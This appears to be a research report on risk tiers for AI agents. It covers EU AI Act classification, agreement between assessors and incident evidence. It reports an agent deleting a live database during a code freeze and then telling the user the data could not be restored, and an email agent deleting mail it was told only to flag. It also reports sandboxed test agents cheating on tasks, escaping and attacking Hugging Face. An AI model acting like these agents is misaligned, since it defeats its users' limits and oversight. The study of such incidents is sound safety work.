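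The study suggests that assessors tiering agents need the same evidence as well as the same rubric. If one assessor reads the intake form and another reads the agent's configuration, they may disagree even if they would judge the same facts identically. Better files would not remove all disagreement, however. Agreement among the judges had a median alpha of 0.81 across the 40 capabilities, but only 0.37 for whether the agent keeps untrusted input separate from its instructions, a basic defence against prompt injection.

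### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and the rest are largely free of obligations under the Act. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, EU legislators assessed the risks in the abstract and wrote the results into the law as categories, so nobody calculates a score for an individual system.

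A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires an outside body to assess it. It can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

The Act does not define "agent", and two agents with the same design can fall into different classes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that screens CVs, which is high-risk, and one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes, which has only transparency duties. The paper also places a customer-service agent that pays refunds below the high-risk level, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the refund agent is high risk because it pays out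 money, so an organisation could apply both schemes correctly and get opposite answers.

A provider, usually the company that develops the system, can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment listed in Annex III. No system that profiles individuals qualifies. An agent that files job applications by date might therefore be exempt, but one that predicts each applicant's performance would not be.

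General-purpose agents fit this approach badly because their developers may not know what customers will use them for. Nannini and colleagues say these developers should either exclude high-risk uses, through both contracts and technical restrictions, or design for the strictest class they can reasonably foresee. A disclaimer alone would not be enough under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines call for assessing each use separately and considering how people will realistically use the system. Customers can also take on a provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs.

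The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until these duties apply, assessors will have no enforcement decisions to show them how to read the harder terms.

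### What happened when people applied the Act

The first large attempt to classify real systems left many of them undecided. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), from a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, sorted 106 systems from ordinary company departments using drafts of the law:

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
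| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear systems were concentrated in certain fields, such as accounting and finance, where they made up seven of the ten. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk, and in marketing, 13 of the 14 were clearly low-risk. Many of the difficulties were over the meaning of terms, such as "safety component" or allocating "tasks" to workers. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its talks with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could be classed as low-risk.

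The study measured uncertainty within one group, not agreement between assessors, because nobody independently classified the systems a second time. It also predates the final law, and the draft guidelines have since clarified some terms. For example, Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that fuel-saving software in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component, even if its maker describes its purpose as efficiency, because a failure could cause an explosion.

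A newer study by a sister organisation, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, assesses 628 German AI startups under the final law. Five language models voted on each product's class, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, often because public descriptions left out how customers would use the product. They judged 142 of the other 559 (25%) to be high-risk. The models' vote matched the final class in 501 cases (89.6%), a kappa of about 0.84.

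That figure overstates independent agreement because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own. The reviewers changed 58 classifications, 57 of them to a less strict class, including 49 from high-risk to low-risk. The models may have been too cautious, as appliedAI Institute concludes, or the reviewers may have been more willing to question strict answers than lenient ones. Reviewers who had not seen the models' answers could have settled this. The study also does not report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

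Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how staff at a company with more than 100,000 employees classified their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. In a pilot, several of the 11 participants misread the question on prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, which often led to the wrong class. Only half of the follow-up survey respondents felt confident using the tool alone. In the main study, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment, whose answer depends on about 20 pieces of legislation. Each person classified a different system, so the study shows why assessors might disagree but does not measure how often they do.

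Assessors agree more easily when they have similar training and the material is fixed. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three types and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. The paper cautions that agreement among people with the same professional background shows consistency but does not show that their interpretation is right. The raters also all worked from the same text, whereas assessors of an agent must first establish what it does.

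### Experts and language models as assessors

Assessors can disagree even when they use an established scoring system. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws, and found that they graded some features of common vulnerabilities inconsistently. In a follow-up, 59 users rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. CVSS has published definitions and years of use behind it, so newer and vaguer agent rubrics are unlikely to do better without training or testing.

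Experts sometimes disagree because they want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three specialists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was poor (below 0.40) on every factor, and lowest (0.087) for professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Disagreement was greatest on the items with the highest stakes. It was also systematic, because the raters held different views about what AI should do for patients, so more practice with the form would not have resolved it. Similarly, if two assessors disagree about whether a wrong $50 refund is a serious harm, their organisation needs to settle that question before it improves the rubric.

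Language models could score agents cheaply, but they also agree more on facts than on judgements. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models rated the risk in 1,200 medical answers. Their agreement on severity (alpha) was 0.71 for statements about dosage, which they could identify from the wording, 0.19 for high-alert medication, which required clinical judgement, and 0.48 for overall risk. If agent tiering follows the same pattern, assessors will mostly agree on permissions and connected systems, which they can look up. They will disagree on impact and blast radius, which they must estimate and which weigh heavily in several formulas.

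Models do better when someone has already described the system clearly. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) gave a language-model system the domain, type, input data and intended use of each AI system, and asked it to classify the AI system under the Act. For high-risk systems, it scored 0.85 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. However, much of the difficulty in practice is working out the intended use, which the test supplied.

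### Who fills in the form

Incentives can lower scores across the board, whereas random errors raise some and lower others. The team that wants to deploy an agent often fills in the form because it knows the agent best, but it also bears the cost and delay of a high tier. appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate prepared for the Commission that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the Act for one product. In 2023, vendors were already telling appliedAI that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk.

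These figures show that deploying teams have a motive to score low, but not that they act on it. There appears to be no study that tests whether teams score their own agents too low. A team could, however, get a lower tier without lying. Suppose an agent could reasonably get either a 2 or a 3 on each of two dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the top tier. An assessor who chose each score by tossing a coin would put the agent in the top tier three times in four, while a team that chose the lower score both times would never put it there.

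Penalties can push assessors toward stricter ratings. appliedAI expected companies to choose the stricter class when in doubt, to avoid the risks of misclassifying a system under the EU AI Act. Companies usually face no fine for setting an internal tier too low, so underrating an agent is probably the greater danger there.

An organisation can check whether teams score their own agents too low by having someone outside the team score a sample of agents without seeing the team's answers. If neither side is biased, each should choose the higher tier in about half of the disagreements. If the outsider chose the higher tier in 15 of 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since 20 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The outsider may also be biased, towards higher tiers, because a risk officer is more likely to be blamed for an incident than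 for a delay. Discussing a few of the agents in detail would help show which side is misreading the rubric.

A countersignature is a weaker check because the countersigner normally sees the proposed tier first, as appliedAI Institute's reviewers did, and may approve a tier they would not have chosen themselves.

### When the agent changes but its tier does not

Two assessors can also disagree because they scored the agent at different times, since even a small change can move a system to another class. appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that plans staff shifts, which might be low-risk under the Act if it uses expected customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it also uses employees' personal characteristics. Software that predicts when factory machines need maintenance may also change class if a customer uses it on wind turbines, which may count as critical infrastructure.

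Changes of this kind involve something visible, such as a new data source or contract, that can prompt a reassessment. Changes in behaviour, whether from a vendor's model update or the agent's growing memory, are harder to notice. Under the Act, a customer that makes a "substantial modification" can become the provider. Nannini and colleagues find it difficult to distinguish such a modification from expected adaptation in agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

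New attacks can raise the risk without any change to the agent. For example, an agent that reads customers' emails becomes more dangerous when researchers publish a better method of prompt injection. Neither Liu and colleagues' triggers for reassessment nor a program that scans configuration files would detect the new attack. Tiers therefore need an expiry date, or somebody who follows security news and can order a reassessment.

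### Tracking dimensions instead of tiers

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed tiers suit AI agents poorly because the relationship between people and agents keeps changing. They propose tracking three dimensions continuously: authority (who makes the decisions), autonomy (how far the system runs without people), and accountability (who answers for the results). Oversight would change when a system crosses a threshold on one of them, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples.

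For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser and record how often doctors override it. If overrides became rare, the system would in effect be making the decisions, but a fixed tier would miss this change because the system's official role would be the same. Engin and Hand would keep tiers such as those in the EU AI Act to set minimum requirements, and use the measurements to adjust oversight within each tier.

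Continuous measurement would also make some disagreements less important. In the earlier example, a one-point difference in the refund agent's impact grade moved its blended score from 14.6 to 17.0 and put it in a different tier. Two assessors with those scores nearly agree, but their disagreement would look much larger if they compared only the tiers.

Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but object that it depends on measuring the dimensions accurately and setting the thresholds well, which they consider hard in practice. Engin and Hand concede that measurement is a challenge and warn that moving the thresholds too often would create confusion, because oversight would change in response to noise.

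The objection is stronger for some dimensions than for others. Two assessors can count overrides and get the same number, although a low count could mean that the system is accurate or that doctors have stopped checking it. Accountability has no obvious unit, so a score for it would depend on the assessor's judgement, just as a tier does. Engin and Hand compare their thresholds to those for body mass index, where 25 marks "overweight" and 30 marks "obese". Researchers can check those cut-offs against records of many people's weight and later health. Calibrating thresholds for agents would require the same incident records as fitting a formula's weights.

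## Do higher tiers see more incidents with AI agents?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI agents in higher tiers have more incidents, and no company, insurer or researcher seems to have released the records needed for one. The existing evidence is indirect: collections of reported incidents, insurers' accounts of their claims, and experiments that recreate past failures.

### What a test would need

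Testing whether higher tiers see more incidents requires much the same records as fitting a formula's weights. The tiers must come from before deployment, because an assessor who already knows that an agent deleted a database will grade it more harshly. The records must also cover the later history of every agent, including those that caused no trouble. The test also needs a measure of how much people used each agent. Suppose a refund agent handles 120,000 requests a year and makes 12 harmful mistakes, while an agent that drafts quarterly reports makes one harmful mistake in its four runs. The refund agent has 12 times as many incidents, but it fails in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks, compared with 1 in 4 for the other agent.

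Comparing tiers requires the same definition of an incident and the same length of follow-up for each one. The comparison also needs to measure severity, since most of the features that schemes score concern how bad a failure would be. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent wrongly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. That equals 8,820 wrong refunds of $50, so one or two events could determine the result of a test that added up losses.

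A tiering scheme ranks agents well if those in higher tiers later have incidents more often than those in lower tiers. It is also well calibrated if the incident rates it forecasts match the actual rates. Suppose a scheme forecasts that 1% of low-tier agents, 5% of medium-tier agents and 10% of high-tier agents will have an incident within a year, but the actual figures are 3%, 15% and 30%. The ranking is perfect, but every forecast is too low by a factor of three. A good ranking is enough for allocating review effort, but setting a cut-off or an insurance premium also requires calibration. The published schemes attach no incident rates to their tiers, so a test could check only their ranking.

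Incidents are rare, so even that would take many agents. Analysts usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of agents needed in each tier is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two tiers' incident rates. Distinguishing an incident rate of 2% from one of 4% requires 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 agents per tier, while distinguishing 2% from 10% requires about 135 per tier.

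### How controls hide a good score

Suppose that, without controls, 10% of top-tier agents and 2% of bottom-tier agents would have an incident each year. The organisation then gives the top tier strict controls that prevent 80% of its incidents, so its rate also falls to 2%. With 1,000 agents in each tier, each tier would have about 20 incidents a year. An auditor might conclude that the tiers were worthless, even though they had correctly identified the more dangerous agents. If the controls prevented 90% of incidents, the top tier's rate would fall to 1%, half that of the bottom tier.

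Weaker controls leave a difference in incident rates between tiers, but detecting it takes more agents. If the controls cut the top tier's rate from 10% to 4%, the number needed rises from about 135 agents per tier to about 1,140.

Monitoring can bias the comparison in the other direction, because top-tier agents are usually monitored more closely and staff notice more of their failures. Suppose both tiers have a true failure rate of 4% a year, but staff notice 90% of failures in the top tier and 45% in the bottom tier. The recorded rates would be 3.6% and 1.8%, so top-tier agents would appear to fail twice as often even though the tiers had no predictive value.

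### Designs that get round the problem

One remedy is to count the incidents that the controls prevent. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 top-tier agents would have had an incident, but the controls prevented it for 80 of them. If the organisation logs every blocked tool call and refused approval, an analyst can add those 80 back to the count. Near misses are also more common than incidents. If they are ten times as common, the analyst compares 20% with 40% instead of 2% with 4%, and needs about 80 agents per tier to detect the difference.

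Reviewers also refuse harmless proposals they dislike, though, so a refused action is not always a prevented incident. When an agent has no approval step, nobody refuses its actions, so its near misses go unrecorded. A fair comparison would need to check every agent's actions with the same detector, whatever the agent's tier.

An organisation can also introduce new controls in stages and choose at random which teams get them first. The agents still waiting show how each tier performs without the new controls. A short delay yields little data, because 135 top-tier agents with a yearly incident rate of 10% would have only about one incident between them in a month. Few organisations would leave an agent that can move large sums unprotected for a year to collect more. A safer version lets the waiting agents propose actions without carrying them out.

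A third design compares agents just above and just below a cut-off. If the top tier starts at 60 points, agents that score 59 and 61 carry nearly the same risk but get different controls. Suppose 5% of agents just below the cut-off have an incident, compared with 1% of those just above it. The top tier's controls then seem to prevent 80% of incidents. If 2% of all top-tier agents have an incident, about 10% would have had one without those controls, assuming the controls work as well on the riskiest agents as on borderline ones.

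Distinguishing a 5% incident rate from a 1% rate would also take about 280 agents on each side of the cutoff. Teams have a motive to get their agents scored just under the cutoff, so an analyst should first check whether scores bunch there. The design doesn't work for Liu and colleagues' rule, because a single grade of 3 puts an agent in the top tier and there is no scale on which two agents could be close to the cutoff.

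The easiest test is to check whether agents with higher scores have more incidents than others in the same tier. This needs no experiment because agents within a tier have similar controls. Narayanan and Nagaraj's middle tier, for instance, runs from 15.2 to 28.5 points. If agents that score 28 have no more incidents than agents that score 16, the score does little to predict incidents within that range.

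### The nearest things to a direct test

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a scheme that lists an agent's tools, data and permissions as a bill of materials lists parts, compares its risk score with one from a second formula that uses different weights. The two rankings correlate at 0.73, but the formulas assign the same label, out of five, in only 46% of cases. Agreement between them would not show that the scores are correct, because both formulas could share a mistake. The paper recommends using the score to sort agents and notice changes, but advises against using it as automatic certification.

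The most relevant figures on real events come from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their registry holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these involved real harm to somebody. The rest are mostly vulnerabilities that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone suffered. The share with real harm rises with autonomy:

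| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Share with real harm | Real harm among field events and accidents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Acts after approval | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 30 of 33 |

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the third column as strong support for tiers based on autonomy. Researchers' findings, which almost never involve real harm, make up 92% of the records about assistants and 44% of those about fully autonomous agents. The trend largely disappears in the last column, which excludes those findings. However, assistants may have few accidents among their records because they are safer, and excluding the findings would then hide that difference. The registry data can't show whether assistants are safer, because nobody knows how many assistants and autonomous agents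 ran without trouble.

The autonomy labels also differ from a tier because Kumar and colleagues assigned them after the event, according to how freely the agent acted during it. An agent that was supposed to ask for approval but acted alone would therefore be labelled more autonomous than any assessor would have graded it beforehand. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

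*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares advance warnings with later events, though for companies rather than agents. It matches 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that the companies involved filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and sorts both into 24 types of risk. In 45% of cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk before the incident. In 50%, it disclosed that type neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

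The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This gap is unsurprising because companies need only disclose what matters to investors. Tiering could have a similar gap if an organisation's form covers only harm to the organisation.

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how many incidents companies had warned of, but not how many warnings were followed by incidents. A test of tiers would need both measures. A company could score perfectly on the first by warning of everything, just as an organisation that put every agent in the top tier would find that every incident involved a top-tier agent. Nearly half of the valid matches between warnings and incidents relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general.

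### Insurers' claims and surveys of companies

Insurers have a financial reason to learn which agents cause losses, but they have little data. Resilience, which insures mid-size and large businesses against cyber losses, reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* that none of its incurred losses in the first half of 2026 came from prompt injection, attacks on AI models or misuse of agents. Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud accounted for 85.3%.

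That zero is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Resilience does not report how many of its clients used agents, and claims can arrive long after the event. Cyber policies may also not cover the most common kind of failure. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, most policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss by using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Reuters adds that such risks are hard to price because there are few past claims.

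Allianz's *AI Risk* likewise describes few confirmed losses and many cases where AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, very few of which involve businesses that only deploy AI.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals had clients with losses "linked to AI risk". The figure is not broken down by tier, so it can't show whether higher-tier agents have more incidents. "Linked to AI risk" could also cover a deepfake scam as well as an agent's mistake, and several respondents may have reported the same loss. Gallagher earns money from selling cover, though that doesn't make the figure false.

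Evidence that governance reduces incidents is no stronger. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines 480 AI incidents. In 24 of them, the organisation had been monitoring its system internally. The paper projects that compliance with the EU AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if all organisations resembled the ones in those 24 cases. But the study includes only incidents, so it cannot show whether monitored systems have fewer of them. The Act also requires monitoring of high-risk systems, so the link between monitoring and compliance is partly circular.

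If a survey did find fewer incidents at well-governed companies, the reason might be that those companies have better engineers or give their agents less to do, rather than their governance. Companies without monitoring may also report few incidents because they don't notice them.

### What incident collections can show

The main public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. Editors curate the first two, while the third groups news reports automatically. Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Few of these concern agents. Scams and fraud using synthetic media, such as deepfakes, were the largest category among the incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026.

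Researchers who pick out the agent incidents reach very different totals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from two of the collections and kept 695. Kumar and colleagues have 487 records, including flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. Wang and colleagues found 253 reports and kept 199. They required an agent to act through a tool and the action to cause harm or achieve an attacker's goal, but accepted demonstrations on products already on sale.

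Like the failure counts in *CORTEX*, these totals can't be turned into incident rates. Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents include 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The rate fell if the number of agents in use tripled over that time, but rose if the number grew by only half. The totals also depend on who publishes reports. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. A single security research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 agent actions in Kumar and colleagues' registry.

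Individual entries need checking as well. When Wang and colleagues compared their 253 records with the most detailed source for each, they corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Another seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

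Incident records are much better at showing how agents fail. Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in ordinary use. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. The agents usually acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 cases), or were able to do something drastic without a confirmation or limit (21 cases). By contrast, 76 of researchers' 89 demonstrations were prompt injection.

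An organisation that tests its agents only for prompt injection would therefore miss most of the failures that have hurt people. The benchmark with 1,054 prompt-injection cases contains no accidents. Attacks still matter, because a successful data theft may stay hidden for months, whereas a company notices at once when its database disappears. More attackers may also target agents once more agents control money.

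An undercount can still provide a lower bound on how common incidents are, a prospect that government users consulted for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) welcomed. But the records lack the detail needed to work out which tiers the failed agents would have had. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the agent's access to tools is unknown for all 487 records, few sources establish whether the action was reversible, and in 390 records it is unclear whether any control worked.

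### What tier would the failed agents have received?

Four incidents are documented well enough to grade roughly. The grades below are hypothetical and use only facts that an assessor could have known beforehand.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless describes "permanent data loss".

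The tier depends on whether the agent's development work could reach live data. Liu and colleagues expect a coding assistant that edits files with approval to be medium risk and one connected to live systems to be high risk. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, an assessor who assumed the test database was separate might score impact at 3, autonomy at 4 and tools at 3, for a total of 8.4 and the lowest tier. An assessor who knew the agent could destroy live data might score them at 7, 4 and 5.5, for a total of 19.0 and the middle tier. Replit began automatically separating test and live databases only after the incident.

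Wang and colleagues tested how much it matters which database the software tests use. They built two offline copies of a similar project, one where the tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary database. In both, agents built on current models were asked to fix a bug under a code freeze. The agents wiped the live records in about half of the runs in the first copy and in none of 15 runs in the second.

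They did the same for 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. These are not real-world failure rates, because every hazard came from an incident that had already happened and the researchers had to fill gaps in the reports. But they suggest that two agents with the same model, tools and task can differ greatly in risk because of a detail in their surroundings, such as whether test and live systems share data. None of Liu and colleagues' twelve dimensions covers that detail. Risk also varied by model. On 63 of the reconstructions, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

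*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, reaches a similar conclusion about pricing. It argues that insurers should set the price by customer, task and the record of the agent's steps, because the loss depends on both what the agent did and where it did it. A single tier for a product sold to thousands of customers would ignore where the agent acted.

In 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, told the email assistant OpenClaw only to suggest deletions. When the conversation grew too long, the assistant condensed it, lost her instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* calls the deletion irreversible and says a sparse audit trail made it hard to reconstruct what the agent had done.

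An assessor who relied on the instruction that a person must approve everything would have given the agent the lowest grade for autonomy. With an impact of 3 for a single inbox, the blended formula gives 4.0, well within the lowest tier. Even an autonomy grade of 4 would raise the score only to 9.4. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the agent is high risk if deleting mail counts as irreversible and medium risk if it counts as partly reversible. The lowest autonomy grade would have been wrong because the approval rule existed only as text in the agent's working memory, where nothing enforced it.

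The AI Incident Database lists a March 2026 case in which an internal agent at Meta allegedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it. An agent that only advises gets the lowest grade for action authority. Liu and colleagues rate a typical assistant for internal documents as medium risk, and the blended formula would give about 3.4 to an agent that reads two internal sources and advises people on consequential decisions. The alleged harm came from the effect of the advice, which neither scheme captures well.

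Whether the case counts as an incident also depends on the definition. If an employee carried out the advice, Wang and colleagues' definition would exclude it, because the agent did not act through a tool. Kumar and colleagues do collect such cases. Of their 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, 31 involved real harm.

**OpenAI, July 2026.** OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models by running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from outside systems. Some agents had impossible tasks and, while looking for a way to cheat, found that they could reach other agents through an internal software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attackers reached internal datasets and credentials.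 Reuters reported no damage from this and similar escapes, but the breach was serious.

Liu and colleagues' rule puts these agents in the top tier because nobody supervised their individual actions. Under the blended formula, their tier depends on whether the assessor trusts the sandbox. If the assessor trusts it and rates impact at 2, the score is 7.2, which is in the lowest tier. If the assessor assumes the agents can escape and rates impact at 10, the score is 31.2, which is in the highest. Many organisations would not have scored these agents at all, since tiering schemes usually apply to agents that are about to go live.

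| Agent | Highest-grade rule | Blended score | What the tier depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit coding agent | Medium or high | 8.4 or 19.0: lowest or middle | Whether it can reach live data |
| OpenClaw email assistant | Medium or high | 4.0: lowest | Whether deleted mail is recoverable |
| Meta's internal adviser | Medium | 3.4: lowest | Whether advice counts as action |
| OpenAI's test agents | High | 7.2 or 31.2: lowest or highest | Whether the sandbox holds |

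The highest-grade rule seems to do best in the table because it puts no failed agent in its low tier, but it puts hardly any agent there, so it would look good on almost any list of incidents. If four in seven real agents were in the top tier, as in Liu and colleagues' illustrations, a random sample of four would include at least three top-tier agents about 43% of the time.

The blended score may be better than it looks, because most incidents can come from the lowest tier even if the tiers are right. Suppose an organisation has 900 low-tier agents, of which 2% have an incident each year, and 100 high-tier agents, of which 10% do. It would see 18 incidents in the low tier and 10 in the high tier, even though each low-tier agent was one-fifth as likely to have one.

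Hindsight affects both columns. Anyone who knows about the shared database will ask about databases, but an assessor in early 2025 had dozens of other facts to consider and no reason to single that one out. The four cases are also unrepresentative. They are on record because they were dramatic or involved well-known companies, and thousands of similar agents that caused no trouble are missing.

A case-control study, which medical researchers use for rare diseases, would reduce both problems. A researcher would collect the original intake forms of agents that failed, add forms from similar agents that did not, and have assessors score them all without knowing which agents had failed. Suppose the assessors put 30 of 50 failed agents in the top tier, and 60 of 200 agents that had not failed. The odds of being in the top tier would be 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 for failed agents and 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43 for the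 rest, a ratio of 3.5. If incidents are rare, top-tier agents would have had about 3.5 times the incident rate of lower-tier agents.

That study would need 250 agents instead of thousands, and it would not need a count of every deployment. Controls could still hide part of the difference, so the researcher would need to know which controls each agent had. Public records include neither the intake forms nor the controls, so only large companies, or an insurer that asked its clients for both, could run the study.

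## Did risk scores in other fields predict harm?

Researchers have run a case-control study of software vulnerabilities, but nobody has run one of AI agents. Studies of company security and medical devices have also compared earlier ratings with later events. The best results came from a score that its developers fitted to recorded attacks. Scores based on expert judgement did worse, though some still beat chance.

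### Severity scores for software flaws

CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, is probably the closest equivalent to an agent's risk score. An assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much data an attack could expose or corrupt. A published formula turns the answers into a base score. Many security teams then apply a cut-off, such as fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more.

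The base score describes how severe a flaw is and does not estimate the chance of an attack. A team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first assumes that those are the most dangerous to leave unfixed. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested that assumption with the case-control method, which linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. The cases were flaws that attackers had exploited, according to records from the security company Symantec. The study compared them with flaws from a national database of all published vulnerabilities, a public collection of attack code, and the attack kits that criminals sell to each other.

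An attacked flaw might appear in Symantec's records partly because of the software it affects or the year it was discovered. An earlier version of the work, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), therefore proposes controlling for software, year and type of damage, and repeating the random sampling 400 times. Allodi and Massacci concluded that choosing flaws to fix just because of their high CVSS scores was no better than choosing at random. Published attack code was a better warning sign, and inclusion in a criminal attack kit was the best.

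### A score fitted to recorded attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on records of past attacks. The model uses each flaw's age, vendor, CVSS features, online discussion and any published attack code, and it recalculates every score daily.

Its developers compare it with CVSS on two measures. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a team would have fixed, and effort is the share of all flaws that it would have to fix to get there. The first version appears in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the third in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), and the fourth in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025:

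| EPSS version | Coverage, about equal for both | Effort with CVSS | Effort with EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 813 flaws | 181 flaws |
| 3 | 82% | 58.1% of all flaws | 7.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 50.7% of all flaws | 6% |

With the fourth version of EPSS, 47 of every 100 flaws that a team fixed would be ones that attackers went on to exploit, compared with about 6 of every 100 under the CVSS rule. A fifth version went live on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports only how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, not its coverage or effort. The score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

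Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so an outside test is valuable. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagined a team that can examine only 5% of newly published flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, then checked which flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days:

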